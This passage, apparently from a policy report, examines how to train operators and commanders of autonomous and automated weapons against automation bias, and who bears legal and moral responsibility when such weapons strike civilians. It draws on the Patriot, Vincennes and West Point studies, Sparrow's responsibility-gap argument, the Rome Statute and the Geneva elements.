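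An operator who trusts a false label may cause one wrongful strike, while a commander who trusts a faulty target profile exposes every vehicle in the area to the same error. But this second mistake is easier to catch before launch, because other people can read the commander's limits, test them on recordings of ordinary traffic and count the false alarms. Before the invasion of Iraq, planners could have estimated that friendly flights would outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one, and considered how much harm even rare misclassifications could do at that ratio.

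The accidents also give some support to software that can interrupt a person. On the Vincennes, a program that compared the altitude the crew reported with the altitude the radar recorded could have warned the captain that the aircraft reported as descending was actually climbing. The same program would not have helped the Tornado, because the machine itself misclassified the aircraft. A software veto that relied on that classification would have allowed the launch.

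## What operators and commanders need to be trained in

Vincennes and Gettysburg show that armed forces must teach crews when their particular system is likely to be wrong, not simply to trust or distrust automation. The rest of their training depends on which decisions they are responsible for.

An operator who approves each strike needs to know what causes the software to make mistakes and how often it makes them. In the launcher case, the recogniser classifies 306 of the 310 vehicles correctly, so its manufacturer could truthfully call it 98.7% accurate. Yet a quarter of the vehicles it marks as launchers are lorries. An operator who has heard only the accuracy figure will expect about one in 80 of the marked vehicles to be a mistake, rather than one in four. The operator also needs practice in rejecting the machine's recommendations under pressure, and must know when to stop a strike,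 when to ask a superior (a launcher in a monastery courtyard) and when to refuse an order (a lorry with farm workers in it).

A commander who sets limits in advance doesn't need to be able to read a thermal image, but does need to understand how area, time and target type change the risk. For instance, a smaller search area helps much less if traffic keeps flowing through it. Adding supply lorries to the target list makes the recogniser nearly useless, because military and civilian lorries look alike. The commander also has to read test reports critically enough to notice when the trials took place in conditions unlike those of the mission, such as in a desert. If the machine decides, the officers who set its certainty threshold and damage limits need the same knowledge.

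Operators and commanders all need training in the law on the use of force and in routinely recording what they saw, what the software recommended, what they decided and why. Without such a record, an instructor can't tell whether an operator checked a vehicle or approved the software's recommendation without checking.

### Experiments on training and trust

The most direct evidence about future officers comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets did the aircraft-identification task from the earlier nine-country experiment, and the researchers compared them with 702 civilians from that experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify each aircraft by its wings and tail before they received advice.

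In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Only about half the trials contained wrong advice, so wrong advice misled cadets roughly 8% of the time and civilians roughly 18%. Cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that it had been through extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still going on. Civilians changed theirs in 11.7% and 11.4% of cases, respectively.

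Cadets rejected good advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice. That may well be true, but these percentages are weak evidence for it. The number of trials matches the number of easy rounds in which an AI gave advice, so the "rejections" probably include people who kept a correct answer because the AI agreed with it.

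Military training may not explain the cadets' better results, because people were not assigned to West Point at random and the two groups differed in other ways. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task itself. They got 77% correct in the practice rounds, while the civilians got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is a reason to doubt that general lessons about AI helped the cadets.

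Short, general lessons on AI could even do harm, since people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to over-reliance in the nine-country experiment. An army with two days for training would probably do better to teach the known failures of one weapon than artificial intelligence in general.

Operators cannot safely rely on the software's explanations alone. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. If the software draws a neat outline around a lorry's load of pipes and labels it "launch tube", the operator may become more convinced that the lorry is a target.

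Exposure to the machine's mistakes has better support, though most of the evidence is older and from outside the armed forces. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, describe a 2005 study in which people coped with imperfect automation if someone had warned them what its faults were and what caused them. Below 75% reliability, people did worse with the aid than without it. The launcher recogniser's marks are right 75% of the time, which is exactly at that threshold, but a laboratory threshold for other tasks is only a rough guide.

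The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes to complete, so it can't show whether operators stay cautious through months of uneventful duty, the condition that worried investigators after the Patriot accidents.

### What was wrong with Patriot training

The Army board that investigated the 2003 shootings criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over high-level judgement. It considered the system too deadly for crews with so little preparation. John Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory agreed and tried to explain how this had happened.

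Drills suit tasks with a fixed order of steps, such as setting up a launcher. An air battle has no fixed order, and several sequences of action can lead to the same result. Yet instructors taught and graded both kinds of work in much the same way. According to Hawley and colleagues, a trainee could pass every separate task and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle. Crews who performed the routines well believed they were ready for combat, and so did their commanders.

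Other habits made this worse. The Army fixed the length of courses and moved everyone through at the same pace, whether or not they had learned the material. Units often practised without an expert observer who could explain why a decision was good or bad. Hawley adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the batteries and at battalion headquarters.

Crews also had little time to learn. Hawley's team compared American Patriot training with two similar jobs:

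| Job | Approximate time to qualify |
|---|---|
| American Patriot officer | 8 months |
| American enlisted Patriot operator | 9 months, including a 19-week course that was more than half maintenance |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months, including service in a unit |
| American air traffic controller for long-distance flights | 28–40 months |

The comparison does not prove that longer training prevents wrongful shots. The Israeli total includes leadership courses and ordinary duty, and Hawley and colleagues do not claim that either benchmark is the right length. But they cite research suggesting that a novice in any complex job needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to become even an entry-level expert, which is more than anyone can get in eight months. Israel also retested its crews regularly and automatically removed anyone who failed from alert duty.

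### What Hawley recommended, and what changed

Hawley's team wanted the Army to begin with a new analysis of the operator's job, since the old task lists dated from a time when operators did more by hand. Instructors would then write scenarios around the most important decisions. The team judged that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same trainees, because they start to recognise it and play to win. Trainees would qualify by performing well in benchmark scenarios of known difficulty, however many weeks that took, and instructors with recent experience would explain why each attempt succeeded or failed.

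More advanced crews would face what the Defense Science Board called "unbriefed surprises". Recreating the 2003 accidents in the simulator is not enough, because crews would learn to recognize those accidents and miss a different one. Hawley and colleagues left open whether beginners should first learn on less automated equipment. Software that filters out detail may save an expert work, but it can also hide the patterns that a beginner must see many times to become an expert.

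They also stressed that crews need time together. The Navy had similarly concluded, after more than ten years of research prompted by the Vincennes disaster, that its crews needed training in adaptive decisions and teamwork. Putting that into practice is harder. Gettysburg, for example, had spent little time with the rest of its group before its accident.

By 2017 the Army had made some of the changes. Hawley, writing that year, thought the most important was that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. Training included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught crews how to query the system about its classification of an aircraft. The Army had also increased oversight of decisions to fire.

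But it had not made the courses substantially longer, and most of the new material was added to the old curriculum. Soldiers still moved on to other jobs before they became proficient. Tests of new Patriot software still produced the same kind of errors, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced something they had not trained for. Hawley had spent years arguing for these reforms, so he had reason to judge partial ones harshly. The test errors are stronger evidence than his general verdict, though he does not say how often they occurred.

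### What law and policy require

Additional Protocol I has required military training in the law since 1977. Article 83 requires states to teach the Geneva Conventions and the protocol in their military training programmes, and authorities who apply these treaties in wartime must know the full text. Under Article 87, commanders must make sure that their subordinates know their legal obligations, to the extent that the commander's level of responsibility requires. Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise commanders on applying the law and on teaching it. None of the three articles covers knowledge of a particular weapon. An operator who knows the rule of precautions may still not know, for example, that the weapon's software confuses lorries carrying pipes with launchers.

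American policy ties training more closely to the weapon itself. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires the armed services to certify that operators have trained in the system's capabilities and in the procedures for using it with appropriate judgement. The services must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. The duty to certify covers only operators, so a battalion commander who sets the limits for a launcher hunt needs no certificate under this clause, even though those limits expose every lorry in the area to the software's errors.

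The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft of the Geneva elements, includes commanders more clearly, saying that states should train both operators and those in the responsible chain of command to understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. It also says that states should prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". Kahn and colleagues note that by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI with similar wording.

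In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to develop and implement an "AI for National Security Curriculum". It is meant to teach relevant personnel to use AI systems according to the rules and to keep up with what the most advanced systems can and cannot do. This general knowledge is useful for a staff officer who works with many programs, but the experiments give little reason to rely on it for a munition operator.

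Congress has considered the risk that people may forget how to do the work themselves. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the retention of "essential warfighter skills". The draft would also require records of how systems select targets, and a repository of failures and near misses. Instructors could use both to build realistic scenarios. Operators can learn a weapon's error patterns only if someone has measured them, but the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check that the weapons work as expected, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

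None of these texts sets a measurable standard for a crew, such as how many false targets an operator must reject, how many hours of practice are enough, or how often to retest. This is reasonable, since one number could not suit both a ship's missile defence and a search for targets among lorries. But a rule could require the armed services to set and justify a pass mark for each weapon before fielding it. The American certification clause would be an obvious place for that rule.

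### An illustrative exercise for the launcher case

The exercise below is invented, and its numbers only illustrate how such a standard might work. Trainees complete seven different simulated hunts, in which the software marks a total of 63 launchers and, mistakenly, 21 lorries, the same three-to-one ratio as in the original case. Some hunts contain no false alarms and others as many as six, so that trainees can't guess how many to expect. The instructors choose lorries that have fooled the recogniser before.

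| Event | What the trainee must do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded false alarms | Judge each vehicle before seeing the software's label, then make a final decision | Reject at least 15 of the 21 lorries and approve at least 45 of the 63 launchers |
| Lost link to two munitions, one of them already diving at an approved target | Approve nothing more for those two, and tell the commander which strike nobody can now cancel | No errors |
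| Twenty lorries full of displaced civilians drive into the area | Operator: report them and hold nearby strikes. Commander: suspend the hunt or redraw its limits | Within one minute, and before any strike near the road |
| An order to strike a lorry that the operator has seen is carrying farm workers | Refuse, and record the reason | No errors |

The pass mark for false alarms needs two parts, because an operator who rejected every vehicle would catch all the lorries but be useless to the army. The test also needs many lorries, because an operator who catches only half of them on average would still catch all three in a single hunt one time in eight. With 21 lorries, that operator would pass this part about 4% of the time, while one who catches 80% would pass about 89% of the time. Comparing trainees' first and final answers would also show instructors how often the label led a trainee to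 abandon a correct judgement.

Choosing the pass mark means choosing how much harm to accept. If an operator who only just passed both parts performed equally well in the real hunt, six strikes would hit about 0.7 lorries on average, compared with 1.5 if nobody checked. An army that finds 0.7 too many has to raise the mark, and a training school shouldn't set the mark alone.

The convoy tests whether a commander understands what an error rate means. A commander who only counts vehicles would have no reason to intervene, because with a 1% error rate, 20 more lorries raise the expected number of false marks only from 3 to 3.2. But if ordinary lorries carry three people each and those in the convoy carry 20, the expected number of people in wrongly marked vehicles rises from 9 to 13. If something about the convoy causes the software to err, it could mark all 20 lorries and put 400 people in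 danger.

Before each launch, commanders should also write down the limits they are setting and how many lorries they expect the software to mark. Instructors can then run the simulation and compare the result with the prediction.

### What training cannot repair

Some failures that look like bad judgement come from the equipment. The large screens on Vincennes did not show an aircraft's altitude in real time. A navy can teach captains to ask for it, but putting it on the screen is more reliable. Patriot's automatic mode has a similar fault, because it gives operators very few chances to influence an engagement. Hawley regards this all-or-nothing design as the system's main problem, and a crew's expertise would not change it.

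Training also can't make up for a lack of time. A crew with a minute to spare can learn to question a doubtful classification, but no course will enable one operator to examine eight incoming missiles in 50 seconds. Practice can't make people good at watching a reliable machine for hours, either. Hawley came to think that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for such a job. Instructors also can't use simulators to rehearse a fault that nobody has discovered.

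Orders can also make good training ineffective. If a unit's procedures require operators to accept the software's label unless they can prove it wrong, even a sceptical operator will approve bad strikes. Kahn and colleagues attribute such errors to the senior officers who wrote the procedures.

An army can tell these problems apart from poor training by repeating the launcher exercise with two minutes for each vehicle, then one minute, then 20 seconds. If experienced operators pass at two minutes and nearly all of them fail at 20 seconds, the commander needs more operators or fewer munitions, not more training for the operators.

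## Who answers for an unlawful attack

Even well-trained people with good equipment will sometimes strike the wrong vehicle. In the launcher case, the families of the three dead farm workers might want a criminal trial, the dismissal of whoever was careless, compensation, or someone to accept the blame. They could get one of these without the others. A court can acquit an officer whom the army then dismisses, and a government can pay a family while denying that anyone did wrong.

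A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes wrongful harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Philosophers mostly argue about whether anyone deserves blame. Lawyers also need a crime that fits what the person did and knew.

### Sparrow's argument

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known case that such gaps exist in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but none that could justify the killing. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime. Sparrow then argues as follows:

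1. In a just war, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths, especially those of civilians. An army that does not care about this treats its enemies "like vermin". The relatives are also entitled to know who killed their family member and why, and no one can prosecute a war crime without a culprit.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. If they disclosed that the machine might attack the wrong targets, whoever used it anyway took on the risk. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
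3. The commander is not responsible either. An officer who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land off target, having accepted that risk. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders do not determine what it does, and it would be unfair to punish the officer for its choices.
4. The machine is not responsible, because only something that can suffer can be a fit object of punishment. People could destroy the machine, but this would not make it suffer in a way that a grieving relative would recognise.
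5. So nobody is responsible, and it is unethical to use such a machine in war.

Sparrow compares autonomous military robots to child soldiers. A child can choose whom to shoot, so the adult who gave the order does not fully control the choice, but the child cannot understand its moral significance. Sparrow expects robots to reach the point where they can choose targets without understanding the moral significance of the choice, and to stay there. If a robot ever became able to suffer as people do, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

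Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. He accepts that existing autonomous weapons are like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and that their users answer for them. The munitions in the launcher case belong in that group. Their recogniser compares a shape with a profile, makes errors at a rate that trials can estimate, and has no aims that could compete with the commander's.

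A munition that kept learning while searching for a target would be closer to Sparrow's machine, because earlier test results would no longer describe how it behaves. Under the December 2025 draft of the Geneva elements, by the GGE on LAWS, states should avoid such weapons by ensuring that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time.

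### Can a commander accept the blame in advance?

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, grant Sparrow most of his premises but reject the one about commanders. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a president or general would agree beforehand to take the blame and punishment for whatever the robots did, even if nothing except that agreement connected them to a particular killing. They acknowledge that this resembles scapegoating but think informed consent makes it fair. A ship's captain similarly accepts blame for subordinates' actions as part of the job. Anyone afraid to sign would have a good reason not to deploy the robots, and if nobody would sign, nobody should use them.

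A commander's signed acceptance of responsibility works well for deciding who should resign, but it is less convincing as a basis for prison. If a volunteer offered to serve a murderer's sentence, a court would refuse, because consenting to punishment does not make anyone guilty. Unlike the volunteer, the commander sent out the machine, but then the decision to launch justifies the blame, not the signature. The signature mainly proves that the commander understood the risk, which could matter a great deal in court. Arkin's responsibility adviser, which makes users type their names before a mission, would produce similar evidence.

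Champagne and Tonkens object that Arkin doesn't solve Sparrow's problem but avoids it by restricting the robot. That is a fair criticism of him as a philosopher, but an army would do better to avoid the problem. Their own proposal also has a practical weakness, because a president who signs the blank cheque may control the government that would have to prosecute.

### Sharing responsibility along the chain of command

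Sparrow looks for one person who deserves the blame. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military hierarchy already distributes responsibility among many people and can do the same for autonomous weapons. The philosopher Kevin Schieman takes a similar view in *The Soldier's Share*. He treats the weapon as a sophisticated tool and focuses on the commander's duty to judge whether a soldier or weapon is fit to be sent out to kill.

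Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl in Iraq and killed her parents and sister. The Army had waived his criminal record to let him enlist. Before the murders he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Green received a life sentence. Schieman thinks Green's superiors were also to blame for leaving him on duty, and would have been even if he had never killed the family. In Schieman's view, a commander has a comparable duty to keep a weapon away from civilians if it cannot recognise them.

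He finds a precedent in Captor, an American naval mine of the 1970s that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. The Navy could not supervise each launch, but it was responsible for the result because it could choose where and when to lay the mines so that they endangered few merchant ships.

The comparison with Green fits a commander who sends the munitions into a farming valley after reading that the software confuses pipe lorries with launchers. It fits less well if testers never found the fault, because Green's superiors had plenty of warning. Schieman answers "so much the worse for fairness" to the complaint that it is unfair to blame commanders for a machine's choices. That attitude is reasonable for an army removing an officer from command but not for a criminal court.

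Sharing responsibility may also leave each person with too little of it. The British inquiry into the Tornado shot down in 2003 found several separate failures, none of which looks serious enough by itself to explain two deaths. Schieman fears the opposite, that many people will be blamed for killings by machines. Good records would help in both cases. Filler argues that an audit trail provides the evidence needed to hold a commander to account and does not excuse the commander.

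People can accept that responsibility is shared and still oppose allowing autonomous weapons. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, analyses responsibility as collective but would prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop. He thinks some weapons with a human on the loop may be acceptable under restrictive conditions.

### Human error leaves gaps too

Sparrow concedes that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to weapons that would typically have this result. Human mistakes already commonly leave nobody to blame. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US Central Command disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, on the ground that nobody had meant to strike a hospital.

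At most, autonomous weapons would therefore widen an existing gap. After Kunduz, investigators could ask the crew what they had seen and whether careful people would have noticed the mistake. When a munition picks the target, investigators have no one to question about that moment, so they have to turn to the people who tested, approved and launched the munition. Those people had more time than an aircrew and should have left documents, which may make their conduct easier to judge, but the gap is wider if they left none.

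*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects Sparrow's reasoning, and finds nothing wrong with autonomous weapons in principle. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes his premise that nobody could punish a machine. Even if a machine can be punished, that would help little in the launcher case, because a loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes.

### The moral crumple zone

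People can also blame the wrong person for an accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for cases in which someone with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the people behind it at the expense of the nearest operator.

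At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve that should have closed stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they shut off the pumps meant to cool the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but wrote that, without "human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that the public story left out the designers of the control room and the managers who had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

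Her more recent example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

A drone operator could easily end up in the same position. Suppose headquarters allows 20 seconds to examine each vehicle, and a quarter of the vehicles the software marks as launchers are lorries. When a munition hits the grain lorry, the log shows that the operator clicked "approve". An inquiry that stops there has found a real mistake but missed its main causes, the time limit and the software's errors. Putting a person in the loop is the usual way to close a responsibility gap, but it creates a crumple zone if that person has no real chance to catch errors. Sparrow noticed an early version of this problem in fighter pilots who must rely on a computer to label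 the aircraft on their screens.

Military inquiries do not always blame the person closest to the incident. The American inquiry cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and Navy investigators blamed people at several levels for the jet lost near the USS Gettysburg. These findings also make the blank cheque proposal seem more appealing, because it moves the blame from an operator to someone with the power to refuse the weapon.

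### Why command responsibility does not fit a machine

In law, command responsibility is narrower than Schieman's idea of a commander's duties. It is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, prosecutors at the International Criminal Court (ICC) must prove that:

- the accused was a military commander, or effectively acted as one, and had effective control over the forces concerned;
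- those forces committed a crime that the court can try;
- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to do so;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation;
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, which Schieman quotes, has a similar rule for superiors who knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that a subordinate was committing or going to commit a breach. An officer who received no warning might escape liability under that wording but still be liable under Article 28 if a competent officer would have asked questions.

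The second element on the list, a crime by the commander's forces, is missing when a munition hits a grain lorry by itself. A crime requires a person with a guilty mind, and the ICC can try only human beings. Because the munition cannot commit a crime, the commander has not failed to prevent or punish one. Green's superiors were in a different position because Green committed murder. Schieman's comparison is therefore a better argument for morally blaming a careless commander than for convicting one.

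The doctrine still applies to the people around the machine. If an operator knowingly approves strikes on farm lorries and the battalion commander hears of it and does nothing, prosecutors could charge the commander. They could do the same if a technician secretly changed the target profile to include every lorry.

IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of ways to adapt the criminal law. One option would be to treat a weapon's act as if a soldier had committed it. But courts would then convict commanders of war crimes for what they "should have known", even though no one had intended a crime. If a country wants to punish careless launches, its legislature should create a specific offence and set the penalty.

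### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Prosecutors do not need to rely on command responsibility if they can show that the commander personally committed the crime by using the munition. An officer who deliberately sends munitions against a village is guilty in the same way as one who shells it. The case is harder when the officer wanted to hit launchers and accepted the risk of hitting the lorries.

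Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision provides otherwise. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014, the ICC's appeals judges interpreted that phrase to mean virtual certainty in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. Pre-trial judges in the same case had earlier thought that foreseeing a risk and accepting it could be enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which had a different statute, convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. It held that wilful attacks on civilians include reckless ones, in which the attacker knowingly takes an unjustified risk, but not merely negligent ones.

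The outcome of the launcher case could depend on this dispute. If nobody checks the marked vehicles, six strikes have a 91% chance of hitting at least one lorry. A commander who knows that and orders the strikes anyway takes a serious risk, and might be guilty under the standard used for Galić. But 91% probably falls short of virtual certainty. With eight strikes the chance would be 98%, and with ten a hit on a lorry would be certain, because only nine of the 12 marked vehicles are launchers.

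Even the commander who sends ten might escape conviction at the ICC for attacking civilians. Under the court's definition, the accused must have intended civilians to be the object of the attack, and this commander intended to hit launchers. Prosecutors could instead charge a disproportionate attack, but they would have to prove the commander knew that the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive". If every lorry carries three people, the original six strikes would be expected to kill 4.5 farm workers and destroy 4.5 launchers. A court might not call that clearly excessive if the launchers were firing on a town.

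An honest mistake about the facts is a defence if it means that the accused lacked the required intent. An operator who believed, even carelessly, that the grain lorry was a launcher did not intend to attack a civilian vehicle. Some national laws also punish negligent killing or neglect of duty. National law matters more than the ICC in such cases because the court concentrates on large-scale crimes, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined it.

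Article 33 excuses a subordinate who obeyed an order only if the subordinate was legally obliged to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The defence would probably cover a crew told to launch munitions into an approved area, but not an operator who obeyed an order to strike a lorry full of farm workers.

The engineers are even less likely to be convicted. Under the Rome Statute, someone who helps with a crime is guilty only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and a company that sells poor target-recognition software has no such purpose. Civil claims can fail too. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system, but a US appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the claims arose from combat.

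### When the state has to pay

A state can be liable for an unlawful attack even if no officer is found guilty, and it cannot escape liability by blaming its software. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict that violates the Geneva Conventions or the protocol must pay compensation "if the case demands", and it is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the expert group in Geneva confirmed in 2022 that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including any that may involve autonomous weapons.

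A state is legally responsible for a strike only if it broke a rule. If the army took every feasible precaution and a munition still hit the grain lorry, the strike may have been a lawful mistake, and in that case the victims' families would have no legal claim. Governments sometimes pay anyway. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability.

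A family with a good claim may also have nowhere to bring it. The courts of one state generally cannot judge the military acts of another. The International Court of Justice upheld this immunity in 2012, even for German crimes of the Second World War. The family would normally need its own government to press the claim, and the government might give it up in a peace settlement. A state could avoid some of these problems by promising to compensate the victims of every mistaken strike by its autonomous weapons, whether or not anyone was at fault.

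### The grain lorry under each division of authority

The table shows how the law would probably treat different versions of the strike. Each entry adds facts to the original case, because the deaths of three farm workers alone do not show who did wrong.

| Who decided | Who could be convicted | Who would more likely face only discipline | When only the state would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | An operator who recognised the lorry as civilian and approved the strike; a commander who knowingly ordered it | An operator who approved without looking; a commander who allowed 20 seconds for each vehicle | The report about the grain never reached the operator because the army's system for passing on reports was inadequate |
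| The commander, in advance | A commander who knew that the munitions would very probably hit lorries, if the court accepts recklessness | A commander who did not read the test results | The army never tested the software on farm traffic, and the commander had no reason to suspect this |
| The machine | An officer who released it knowing that it could not tell lorries from launchers, under the same condition; an engineer who deliberately included civilian lorries in the profile | Officials who skipped a required review | Many small faults in design, testing and approval combined, and none amounted to an offence |

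Discipline can include a reprimand, the loss of a command or dismissal. Some countries could also prosecute the people in that column for negligence.

In the original version, the operator honestly mistakes the lorry for a launcher and would probably not be guilty of a war crime. Requiring an operator's approval therefore does not guarantee a conviction, but it makes one possible in the worst cases, when the operator can see who is on the lorry. A commander who decided at noon knew nothing about that lorry, so prosecutors would have to rely on what the commander knew about the risk to lorries in general, and the law is unsettled on that point.

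If the machine decides, officials and engineers make more of the important choices, and they may never have heard of this valley. They are more likely to have left test reports and signed approvals, which would help an inquiry, but less likely to have had the state of mind that a war crime requires. The state's responsibility therefore matters most when the machine decides, though it also matters if the commander decided in advance and took reasonable care.

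### What the Geneva elements say about accountability

None of these rules helps if nobody establishes what happened. More than 150 people, most of them children, died when a strike hit a primary school in Minab on the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran in February 2026. Al Jazeera's *Can AI systems make moral decisions in war?* reports that the Maven software helped with the strikes that day. Four months later the Pentagon's investigation had stalled. Bloomberg traced the error to outdated satellite intelligence. If so, the person who should have updated it may matter more than the person or software that selected the target.

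The December 2025 draft of the Geneva elements deals with investigation directly. In it, the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed on these points about accountability:

- States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about the weapons throughout a weapon's life, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.
- States must ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.
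- States should provide understandable controls, guidance and training.
- States must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations.
- States must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations, and to respond to them.

The duty to investigate would help the farm workers' families most, although an army would be investigating itself. The other clauses refer to "applicable international law", so they do not settle whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. They also do not create an offence or a right to compensation. Anews reports that the experts may recommend turning the instrument they are developing into a binding protocol.

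In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the clause on machines and added that responsibility can be meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapons. This claim is persuasive for individuals, since it is unfair to blame an operator who had no real chance to prevent a strike. It is less true of states, which can owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no one controlled the munition when it struck.

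### How people assign blame

Surveys show whom the public would hold responsible. Moshkina and Arkin, in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, analysed 430 online responses collected in 2007. Of the respondents, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some belonging to more than one group. Another 116 had none of this experience. They all answered the same questions about a human soldier, a robot that a soldier controls and a robot that makes its own decisions, including about lethal force.

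In a survey by Moshkina and Arkin, an average of 85% of respondents accepted the use of a human soldier across six roles, such as sentry duty and direct combat, compared with 73% for a controlled robot and 51% for an autonomous one. Respondents assigned more responsibility for lethal mistakes to the robot and its designers as control moved away from the soldier. But the participants chose to take part, often after seeing an advertisement in a robotics newsletter or magazine, and Moshkina and Arkin warn that the sample does not represent the wider population.

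In the three studies of *AI in the Sky* (2019), the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues compared how people judge humans and machines. Participants read about a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone that had to decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching it might kill a child, while cancelling the strike might allow a terrorist attack. About 72% of participants were comfortable judging the AI morally, and 51% the drone. Among them, more than 80% thought the missile should be launched, whoever was deciding.

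Participants nevertheless blamed humans and machines differently, depending on whether they launched or cancelled the attack. The researchers attribute this to people more readily seeing a pilot as part of a military hierarchy, which can justify what the pilot does. Malle and Scheutz (2021) reviewed this research in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* and also found that many people are willing to judge machines morally and expect them to follow the same norms as humans.

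People may also feel less responsible for a decision when a machine helps them make it. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, military cadets acted as drone operators with no AI, an AI that favoured aggressive action or one that favoured restraint. They reported feeling less responsible when either AI was helping. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials, but an indirect measure of their sense of control rose in those trials. If trained operators react the same way, they may feel less responsible for a strike even though a record of their approval makes them the easiest people to blame.

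These findings describe how people assign blame, and people can be wrong. The newspaper readers who blamed the operators at Three Mile Island did not know how badly the control room displayed the water level. Participants in an experiment are also told who decided and what was at stake, whereas investigators have to find this out. A participant who blames an AI may be picturing a machine that acts alone, but a real munition has a commander who set its limits and officials who approved it.

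The surveys are still useful to an army that wants people to accept the outcome of an inquiry. If the farm workers' families blame the machine, investigators will need to explain who chose its target profile, who sent it into the valley and what they knew about the lorries.
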